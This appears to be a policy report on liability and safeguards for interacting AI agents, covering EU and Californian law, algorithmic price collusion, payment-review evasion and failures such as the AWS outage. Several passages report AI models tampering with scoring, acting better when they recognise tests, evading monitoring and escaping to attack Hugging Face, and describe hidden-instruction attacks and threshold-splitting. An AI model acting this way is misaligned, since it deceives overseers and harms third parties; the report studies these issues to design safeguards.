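Better information can make the excess payments unnecessary. If the court can tell from logs that each deployer's agents added 40 to the harm, it can charge each one 40, for a total of exactly 200. But logs can't be used to divide the harm from a crash that needed eight sellers at once. Negligence would also work here if the court knew which precaution to expect and could check who took it. The careless deployers would split the remaining harm, so each would always pay 40, and careful deployers would pay nothing.

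### Comparing the remedies

Strict liability makes a deployer pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* compares the deployer to the owner of a tiger, who pays if the animal bites a neighbour, however well it was trained or guarded. The victim no longer has to prove what the deployer should have foreseen. Porcaro argues that American law already has a suitable category, ultrahazardous activity, because some of advanced AI's risk to digital infrastructure cannot be removed. The main objection for interacting agents is that the victim still has to prove causation. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could restrict open-source development and push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible, because a company cannot supervise everyone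 who runs a model it has published openly, and it may prefer to do its customers' work itself if it has to pay for their mistakes.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any responsible firm, which can then seek contributions from the others. This protects the victim when some deployers are bankrupt or missing, but the richest firm may pay for the carelessness of others. The rule also does little for prevention when every firm is solvent. After contributions, each of the five deployers has paid a fifth of the loss, so its precaution still saves it only 8. Britain's equal split of fraud losses between two payment firms has a milder form of this weakness, since each firm keeps half of what its own precautions save.

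Under market-share liability, firms pay in proportion to their sales when nobody can tell whose product did the harm. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1980 for makers of DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it. The DES makers had sold essentially the same drug, but two automated purchasing agents may carry very different risks, and a careful deployer would pay as much per sale as a careless one. A deployer's incentive to take precautions would also depend on its market share. If a precaution costs 20 and reduces total liability by 40, a deployer with 60% of the market would save 24 and take the precaution, while one with 10% would save only 4 and would not.

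Compulsory insurance deals with firms that cannot pay, and an insurer can demand precautions before it sells a policy. The weakness of insurance is that agents may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a yearly bill above $20 million would come less than once in 500 years. If all the agents fail together once a century, the average is the same, but the bill that year is $1 billion. The insurer also needs a forecast to set the premium, and it has little experience to base one on. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb.

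Some possible losses are too large for any company or insurer to cover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal such a risk, even when nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. Suppose a developer can pay at most $1 billion, and its agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, but under ordinary liability the developer would expect to pay only $1 million. If a related smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, an extra $90 million in damages for that accident would make up the $9 million difference. This would restore the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe, with damages it can still pay.

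Weil's remedy requires the court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, which is the kind of forecast that liability was meant to avoid. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the correct award would be $9 million. The developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the United States, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, so an award of $90 million for an accident that did $1 million of harm would probably not survive an appeal.

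### The revised European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Its original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive covered only those placed before that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this one-day gap by applying the new rules from 9 December. The rules can also cover an older agent if an update or continued learning changes it substantially, because it then counts as a new product.

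Several provisions address the difficulties that interaction creates.

| Difficulty | What the Directive provides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the behaviour | A manufacturer stays liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour | A manufacturer can escape by proving that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence |
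| Other products contributed | Courts consider how products expected to work together affect one another | Only reasonably foreseeable effects count |
| The victim cannot explain the failure | Courts must presume a defect or causation if proof is excessively difficult and the victim shows it is likely | The manufacturer can rebut the presumption |
| Several firms are liable | The victim can claim the whole loss from any of them | Each firm must first be liable for the same damage |
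| The liable firm is bankrupt | Member states may set up compensation schemes | They do not have to |

More importantly, only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property used solely for work and data used for work are excluded. If an agent deletes someone's only copies of family photographs, that person can claim the cost of recovering them. If it deletes a company's customer records or spends $10,000 on the wrong goods, the Directive gives no compensation. Losses from a market crash are also excluded because they are purely financial. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses of its AI agent. The Directive forbids contracts that exclude liability for the damage it covers, but this ban does not apply to purely financial losses.

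It also focuses on manufacturers. A company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, but a company that only uses the agent generally does not, and claims against it depend on national law.

National governments had until 9 December to put the Directive into their own law. Germany had taken significant steps by late October, while Spain was at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain's Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar change, which would treat software and AI as products, and expects to report late that year (The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026)).

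### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second European law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A European Parliament committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

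In October 2026, members of the Parliament argued over reviving it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties and fines, which do not compensate victims.

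Italy has acted alone. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from a liability insurer. The right to claim from the insurer matters if an insured deployer has disappeared or has no money.

### California's ban on one defence

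California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

A defendant that cannot escape liability by blaming its own automated agent may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Suppose an insurer's pricing agent and thousands of shopping agents react to one another in a spiral that causes harm. The insurer could still argue that the shopping agents caused the spiral, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

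### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents led to four legal actions within one week around the end of September. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. A California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's unfair competition law. A Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible liability for harm to consumers became public, and California's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI. None of the four is a damages claim by a company that an agent hacked, so they will not directly settle how much a developer owes its victims.

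*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Some politicians want legislation to settle it. Senators from both American parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

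Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A fine could supply the payment beyond the victims' losses that Holmström's solution requires, and because the money goes to public funds, it would not give anyone a reason to welcome an attack.

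Incidents during testing may fall outside both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the AI Act does not apply while a model is in testing, but does once the model escapes and affects the EU market. Legal experts disagree about this. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could protect a developer whose internal research model broke out. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a related concern from the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori that a manufacturer might argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. The Directive's preamble describes this defence as covering cases where another *person* caused the product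 to leave, so it may not fit an AI agent that escapes by itself, because the agent is not a person in law.

Despite these doubts, the Hugging Face attack is a fairly easy case for liability. All the agents that took part were OpenAI's, so a court would not have to decide which agent found the way in or how much each one contributed, and the company could afford to pay. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, Hugging Face would have had to trace every company and work out how much each one's agents contributed. Each company could also have argued that the attack would have succeeded without its agents.

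## How learning agents adapt to safeguards

Liability, like any safeguard, changes behaviour, but not always as its designers intended. A deployer facing large damages might add a spending cap, or move its riskiest agents into a separate company with no assets to lose. Agents that learn can make similar changes by themselves, so a safeguard can stop working even though nobody has attacked it. For example, if small payments go through faster than large ones, an agent may start making small payments, even if nobody told it why the large ones were slow.

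### Four ways of adapting

Anticipation means acting before a known threshold takes effect. The magnet effect of trading halts is an example, though *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the evidence for it as mixed.

Substitution means switching to something the safeguard does not control. If a company stops its sales agent from paying refunds above $50, the agent can offer an unhappy customer a $200 discount instead.

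An agent can also improve the number used by a safeguard without improving the outcome it is meant to measure. For example, an agent judged on how many complaints it resolves could mark complaints as resolved without helping anyone.

Selection changes a population of agents even if no single agent learns anything. Suppose 5% of a marketplace's agents happen to split large payments into small ones. Each month, a review of large payments removes 20% of the other agents, and deployers replace them with copies of agents still running. The splitters' share would rise to 43% after a year and 92% after two. Hiding the review's threshold would make it harder for agents to anticipate the review, but would not stop this shift.

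### Why past behaviour is a poor guide to a new rule

Economists described this problem in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models of past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the behaviour in these models came from decisions people had made under the old policies, and that people would decide differently under new ones. Suppose 90% of a marketplace's fraud losses come from payments above $10,000. The Lucas critique implies that the marketplace should ask how fraudsters would respond to a review of those payments before expecting it to catch 90% of the losses.

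In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Similarly, payment size is a useful sign of fraud only while fraudsters have no reason to change it.

The marketplace could keep updating its rule as behaviour changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of updating for models whose predictions influence what they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the new model changes the rates again. The process settles if it reaches a fixed point, where retraining on the results of using a model produces the same model.

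A payment threshold can work the same way. Suppose the marketplace wants to review the largest 1% of payments and recalculates the threshold every month. If the current threshold is T, agents' payments under it lead to a new threshold of:

f(T) = 4,000 + 0.5T

Starting at $10,000, the threshold falls to $9,000, then $8,500, then $8,250, and approaches $8,000. At $8,000 the calculation gives $8,000 again, so this is the fixed point. The process settles because a $100 change in the threshold moves the next one by only $50. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if behaviour is not too sensitive to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

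They also show that a stable model need not be the best one. If agents always kept their largest payments 10% below the threshold, the threshold would fall to $9,000, then $8,100, then $7,290, and would be stable only at zero, where staff would review every payment. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, describes conditions under which several models that retrain at once also settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea of stability from a single model to a mixture of models. A rule is stable in this sense if it fits the behaviour it produces, but that behaviour may still be harmful.

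### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it doesn't forbid high prices themselves. Programs that arrive at high prices without an agreement may therefore not break the law. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at high prices in this way.

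Two simulated sellers repeatedly chose among 15 prices, each knowing only the two prices from the previous round. They used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as some of the simulated fund investors. After each round, a program updated its estimate of what the price it had just charged was worth:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

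Here α is the weight on new experience, and δ, usually 0.95, is how much a dollar of profit counts when earned one round later. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured profit on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the most the sellers could earn by acting as one company. Average profits ended between 70% and 90%. In one setting, average profit was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

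To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Programs without memory, which could not punish price cuts, priced close to the competitive level.

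Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in nearly the same market and also found high prices. But when they forced a seller to *raise* its price, its rival still cut prices in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, every combination of starting prices led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. They also calculated that each seller's most profitable alternative strategy would have increased its profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers never tried this strategy, not because it would have failed.

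Calvano and colleagues had argued against a mechanical recovery by noting that, after a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. This looks like punishment, but it would not deter a seller that had found the better strategy.

The explanation affects which remedies would work. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and paired each seller with one from another run. This reduced the gap between prices and the competitive level by 80%, so a marketplace might lower prices by regularly changing which sellers compete. When Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test with learning switched on, profits fell from 85% to about 20%, but then rose and settled somewhat below the old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

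### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a simulated financial market. In the basic version, two Q-learning programs know what an asset is worth, while other investors trade for reasons unrelated to its value. If the programs trade heavily on their knowledge, the price moves towards the asset's value and leaves them less profit. They earn more together if both trade less, but each could gain in the short run by trading more.

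The programs learned to trade less heavily in two ways. When there was little random trading, a large price movement probably meant that somebody had traded heavily, and the programs responded by trading heavily for a while. When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but unlucky losses still taught the programs to avoid heavy trading, through the same hot stove effect that misled the Q-learning fund investors. In both cases the programs earned more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected the asset's value less accurately.

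The trading programs' extra profits were largest when random trading was either very low or very high. A regulator that added noise to prices to stop programs from coordinating might therefore weaken one cause of these profits and strengthen the other.

### Whether the results hold in real markets

Both experiments took place in simulated markets, and the programs learned slowly. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed from about 400,000 to several million rounds to settle, and the traders in Dou and colleagues' needed between 20 million and 50 billion.

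| Rounds needed | At one an hour | At one a second | At one a millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 114 years | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 20 million | 2,300 years | 231 days | 5.6 hours |
| 50 billion | 5.7 million years | 1,584 years | 579 days |

Petrol prices in Germany change about once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) discusses research that found profit margins there rising over a couple of years after many stations adopted pricing programs. At that rate of price changes, programs like Calvano and colleagues' sellers would need far longer to learn, so either the stations' programs learned differently or margins rose for another reason. Dou and colleagues point out that firms can save time by training programs in simulations first, but the tests with new partners suggest that much of what a program learns with one rival does not transfer to another.

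There are also doubts about the programs studied. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and reports that Q-learning sellers do not collude if they experiment enough. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) likewise finds that high prices among programs without memory eventually disappear with enough experimentation, though they can persist in the short run. Most studies give all the programs the same settings, which *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls highly unrealistic. But its results suggest that differences between programs can make collusion worse.

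Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of "collusion" for behaviour without agreement or intent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that some economists call collusion genuine if punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs merely fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Customers pay the same high price in both cases, but a new seller willing to experiment could break spurious collusion more easily, because it would face no punishment.

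### A review that agents learn to avoid

Suppose a marketplace holds every payment above $10,000 for a day for staff review. A purchasing agent needs to buy $30,000 of equipment, and its deployer rewards it for fast delivery. A single payment would wait a day, but four payments of $7,500 would go through immediately. After a few purchases, the agent splits every large payment. The marketplace then sees fewer large payments and may wrongly conclude that the risk has fallen.

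The marketplace could instead draw a new secret threshold for each payment, with every amount between zero and $20,000 equally likely. A payment of $7,500 would then have a 37.5% chance of review. If an agent splits $30,000 into *n* equal payments, where *n* is at least 2, the chance that staff review at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1.5/n)ⁿ

This is 85% for four payments and never falls below about 78%, however many there are. Splitting therefore helps the agent little, even if it knows how the marketplace draws the thresholds. However, drawing thresholds this way also delays some small payments from honest customers. A $1,000 payment, which the fixed threshold never delayed, now has a 5% chance of waiting a day. Drawing thresholds only between $5,000 and $15,000 would spare these customers, but agents could then avoid every review by paying $5,000 at a time.

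A cumulative limit would count all of a deployer's payments together. If staff review everything after the first $10,000 in a day, splitting a payment within that day no longer helps. The agent can spread its purchases over several days, but no more than $10,000 a day escapes review. This rule is hardest on busy customers, such as a café chain that exceeds the limit by making 50 payments of $300 every day. The marketplace could give established customers higher limits, but some agents might then behave well only until they had earned one.

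The marketplace could also base reviews on outcomes, such as the number of disputed payments. Large and small payments would get the same treatment, so agents would have no reason to split large ones to avoid delays. Honest customers would face no delays until something went wrong, but the first victims would lose money before anyone investigated. If a review starts after ten disputes over payments of $7,500 each, the losses have already reached $75,000. Mistakes that harm people who seldom complain would also tend to go uncorrected.

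The cumulative limit is the best main safeguard for payments because the possible loss grows with the total amount. A trigger on disputes could supplement it by catching repeated small losses that never reach the limit.

### AI models that exploit scores and recognise tests

Q-learning programs need many rounds to find a weakness in a rule, but an agent built on a language model may need none because it can read the rule and reason about it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of other tasks. METR thought the rates differed partly because the model could see the scoring code only in the first set.

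This is some evidence for keeping a safeguard's details secret. But secrecy can also give agents a reason to search for them, as METR thinks happened in the Hugging Face attack.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training reduced o3's rate of covert misbehaviour in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it believed this, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Evaluators have also reported models trying to evade monitoring. The rates above are for 2025 models and may not apply to newer ones.

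If an agent can recognise tests, a trial can understate its failure rate no matter how long the trial runs. Suppose an agent makes a harmful choice in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the trial will show a failure rate of about 0.1%. Running more tests would reduce the random error in that estimate without bringing it closer to 1%. To find the discrepancy, the developer would have to compare the trial result with the failure rate in ordinary use, while strictly limiting the agent to keep the possible harm small.

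### Which safeguards depend least on agents staying the same

The table ranks the safeguards by how much they depend on agents not adapting, with the least dependent first. The order is a judgement, because no experiment has compared them all.

| Safeguard | Dependence on agents not adapting | How adaptation could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding an ability | Very low | The agent gets another agent to act for it |
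| Hard cap outside the agent | Low | Harm moves to something the cap does not count |
| Delay on every action | Low | Agents start more actions, or start them earlier |
| Reversal of harmful actions | Medium | Agents come to favour actions that people cannot reverse |
| Liability, or a trigger on outcomes | Medium | Harm moves to people who do not notice or complain |
| Halt at a known threshold | High | Agents hurry to act before the halt |
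| Review above a fixed size | Very high | Agents split their transactions |
| Approval after a clean trial | Very high | Agents behave better during the trial |

Hard caps rank near the top because they stay in force no matter what an agent learns, but each one limits only the quantity it applies to. A spending cap would not stop two selling agents from learning to charge high prices, because doing so requires no spending.

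A price cap would address that harm directly, but the regulator would need to know the approximate competitive price. A cap set too high can help sellers coordinate by giving them all an obvious price to charge. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, found evidence of this among American credit card companies in the early 1980s, when many states limited interest rates.

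People also adapt to caps. A cap that often blocks useful work gives staff a reason to raise it, and deployers may prefer marketplaces with looser caps. Citigroup, for example, had loosened one of its checks two years before its mistaken sale.

Withholding an ability is therefore more robust than a hard cap if the agent can do its job without that ability. If the agent needs it, a cap is the best protection against the kind of loss it limits, provided that every action that could cause that loss is checked against the cap. A marketplace that caps spending can test whether harm has moved elsewhere by lowering the cap for a randomly chosen tenth of its agents. If those agents then offer larger discounts or cause more disputes than the rest, the cap needs to cover more than spending.

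## Which conditions of trading venues hold for AI agents

A cap stops only the actions that pass through the check enforcing it. Every order on an exchange passes through such a check, because an order has no effect until the exchange matches it. AI agents can act through email, payment accounts, databases and other agents, and no single organisation runs all of these. Trading venues have several advantages of this kind, so a safeguard that works there may fail among agents even if its design is sound.

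### The argument and its six premises

The case for carrying market safeguards over to AI agents assumes that:

1. Every action passes through a point that somebody can close.
2. A common signal shows when something is wrong.
3. Stopping for a while does little harm.
4. Somebody knows who the participants are, and they can pay for damage.
5. Records allow people to reverse harmful actions.
6. One authority covers the whole system.

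Markets do not fully meet these conditions either. In March 2020, for example, CME had to stop futures trading by hand. But no safeguard needs all six conditions, so a missing condition rules out only some of them.

| Safeguard | Conditions it depends on most |
|---|---|
| Cap or delay | A point that somebody can close |
| Halt of the whole system | A point that somebody can close, a common signal, a harmless stop and one authority |
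| Kill switch for one participant | A point that somebody can close, and known identities |
| Cancellation or rollback | Reliable records, and an authority that binds both sides |
| Liability | Known identities and the ability to pay |

### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and the only common rules are standards that some deployers adopt voluntarily.

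| Condition | One organisation | Shared rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point that somebody can close | Yes, if it also stops the agents' helpers | On the shared platform | Only within each provider's own service |
| Common signal | The organisation can build one | Members must share data | None |
| Harmless stop | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Known participants who can pay | Yes, for losses within its means | If the rules require identification and deposits | Often neither |
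| Records for reversal | Yes, for internal changes | If members can join their logs and agree to cancel | Rarely |
| One authority | Yes | For members only | None |

A system can move from one setting to another without its owner choosing this. If a shop builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the shop's agent is dealing with a program that nobody at the shop governs.

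For now, most business agents seem to belong in the first column. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mainly used agents for internal work that staff could check or for narrow tasks with customers, and they rarely connected agents on purpose. However, Reid and colleagues consulted only a selection of companies, and consumers were already using agents with far fewer restrictions.

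Three failures outside AI help to test the premises, because each system met several of the conditions and still failed.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, owned every program involved in its outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that publishes the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services rely. Three copies of a program updated these addresses independently, so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy checked that its list was the newest only once, at the start, then ran late and wrote that list over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database without an address. People had to repair this because the automation could not.

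Engineers located the fault in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's servers had to renew its connection with each one, and so many were waiting that attempts expired before it could complete them. Suppose it can process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after 5 minutes. With 2,000 in the queue, a new attempt would have to wait 20 minutes, so it expires before the system reaches it. Expired attempts rejoin the queue, so the system stays busy without making progress. Engineers got it working again by limiting new requests and restarting machines to clear the queue.

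An automatic safeguard that checks equipment then caused more trouble. It tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Connection errors eased after engineers switched off part of the safeguard.

AWS had the authority to stop anything and the records to find the cause. But it couldn't stop the database without harming everyone who used it, including people outside the company. The outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS could still safely disable the programs that changed the addresses, and it did so worldwide once the addresses were correct. An operator of AI agents could likewise block new changes while still letting users read from existing services.

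### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

An electricity grid has known participants, detailed records and legal rules, but stopping part of it can endanger the rest. Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Many of them also help hold the voltage down, so each disconnection can raise it further for the rest.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how this happened in Spain. Starting at 12:32:57, three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts of generation in 20 seconds. Four seconds later, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

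The grid's automatic defence worked as designed and switched off some customers. Switching off customers helps when generators cannot meet demand, but it could not stop a failure driven by high voltage. Spain also had equipment that lowers voltage, but staff had to connect it by hand. They had connected about 58% of its capacity by 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest.

The investigators found several interacting causes. Many protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected. Restarting was also slow, with Portugal's grid fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m., according to Power Peak Digest.

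AI agents that pause to protect themselves could spread a failure the same way. Suppose ten agents share 900 tasks an hour and each can handle 100. If one pauses, the other nine have exactly 100 each. If a second pauses, the remaining eight have 112.5 each and become overloaded, so they pause as well. The operator could prevent this by limiting how many agents may pause at once, or by refusing new tasks when the first agent pauses. After its outage, AWS chose a similar limit on how much equipment one automatic safeguard can remove.

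In all three of Reid and colleagues' settings, whether a stop is harmless depends on the task. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has tried out agents that detect network failures and move important applications to working equipment. A general halt during a network failure would stop the repairs.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges publish their prices, hold deposits from traders who borrow and can reject any order, but no authority can halt all of the exchanges. On 10 October 2025, prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and exchanges' programs began liquidating, or closing, the positions of traders who had borrowed. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in about a day.

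Suppose a trader deposits $10,000 and holds $100,000 of a currency. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange's program sells the currency before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price, arbitrageurs' trades lower it on other exchanges, and programs there sell their own customers' holdings. If one exchange halts, traders who need cash can sell on another, which lowers the price there.

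Prices were public but differed between exchanges, so they did not provide a common signal. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but fell much less on other exchanges. Binance valued customers' deposits using prices on its own market, so a local disturbance caused some of the liquidations. Binance later said it had paid affected customers about $283 million. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could likewise mistake a local fault for a general one if it used only its own data.

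This episode shows how selling can spread when venues have no common halt, but not how much a common halt would have helped. A known threshold could also have had a magnet effect.

### How long trouble goes unnoticed

Detecting trouble is often much quicker than finding its cause or the party responsible.

| Event | First response or public warning | Time to find the cause or the responsible party |
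|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Automatic pause within seconds of the steepest fall | Almost five months |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Automatic defence within seconds, but it failed | Almost 11 months |
| AWS outage, 2025 | Engineers began work immediately | 50 minutes to locate the fault |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Public disclosure five days after the attack began | Nine days for OpenAI to link it to its own agents |

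The figures in the last column measure different things. OpenAI had to recognise its own agents, while the Iberian investigators had to explain an entire blackout. The delay at OpenAI matters more for control, because only OpenAI could switch those agents off.

The flash crash and the blackout produced obvious signals, a plunging price and a rising voltage, but an intrusion may produce no signal that the system's owner is watching. Reid and colleagues warn that when harmful instructions spread between organisations, each may see only a small local oddity, such as an unexpected request from an agent. Members of a shared marketplace could combine their observations, but in an open environment nobody has the job of collecting them.

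### Who is behind an agent, and what its records prove

Exchanges deal with member firms that have passed checks and hold capital. By contrast, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of about 88 agents per person. If a marketplace capped each agent's spending at $1,000 without knowing who owned it, an owner with 88 agents could spend $88,000. An owner could also have many agents recommend one another, which Reid and colleagues call a Sybil attack.

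Records are only useful for reversing actions if they are accurate. In 2025, four AI agents from different developers were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment. One invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Restoring an earlier version of the files would not have helped unless somebody had also corrected what the agents remembered.

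When agents belong to different organisations, each log shows only part of what happened. The organisations can combine their logs and sign them digitally, so nobody can alter an entry later without others noticing. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves that an organisation stands by its record, not that the event took place.

### Which safeguards survive

The table applies these findings to the main safeguards. It assumes that stopping is safe, which the operator has to check for each task.

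| Safeguard | One organisation | Shared rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Works if helpers share the cap | Works on the platform if each owner has one cap | Protects only against the deployer's own agents |
| Delay | Works | Works if members cannot easily trade elsewhere | Costs a careful deployer business |
| General halt | Works if it reaches all helpers | Works on the platform | Unavailable |
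| Kill switch | Works if it reaches all helpers | The platform can suspend an agent's access | Only the owner or a provider can act |
| Reversal | Works for internal changes | Works within an agreed cancellation period | Depends on the other party's consent or a court |
| Liability | Of little use for internal losses | Works if members pay deposits | Fails if nobody can find the owner |

When one organisation governs all the agents, it can use nearly all the safeguards, but only if it can reach every agent. Reid and colleagues recommend passing each shutdown message on to the agents' helpers, and giving every helper a time limit so that it stops even if the message does not arrive.

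A platform's shared rules come closest to the conditions of an exchange, but they do not apply outside the platform. The security company Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions could make an agent open a new chat connection, through which an attacker's program could send it messages. Halting activity on the platform would not close that connection. A deployer can guard against this by letting its agents connect only to approved services.

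### Agent identifiers

Reid and colleagues expect the missing conditions to be much easier to put in place now than after large numbers of agents depend on other arrangements. Identifiers come first, because without them a marketplace cannot apply one cap to each owner or keep an agent suspended for long.

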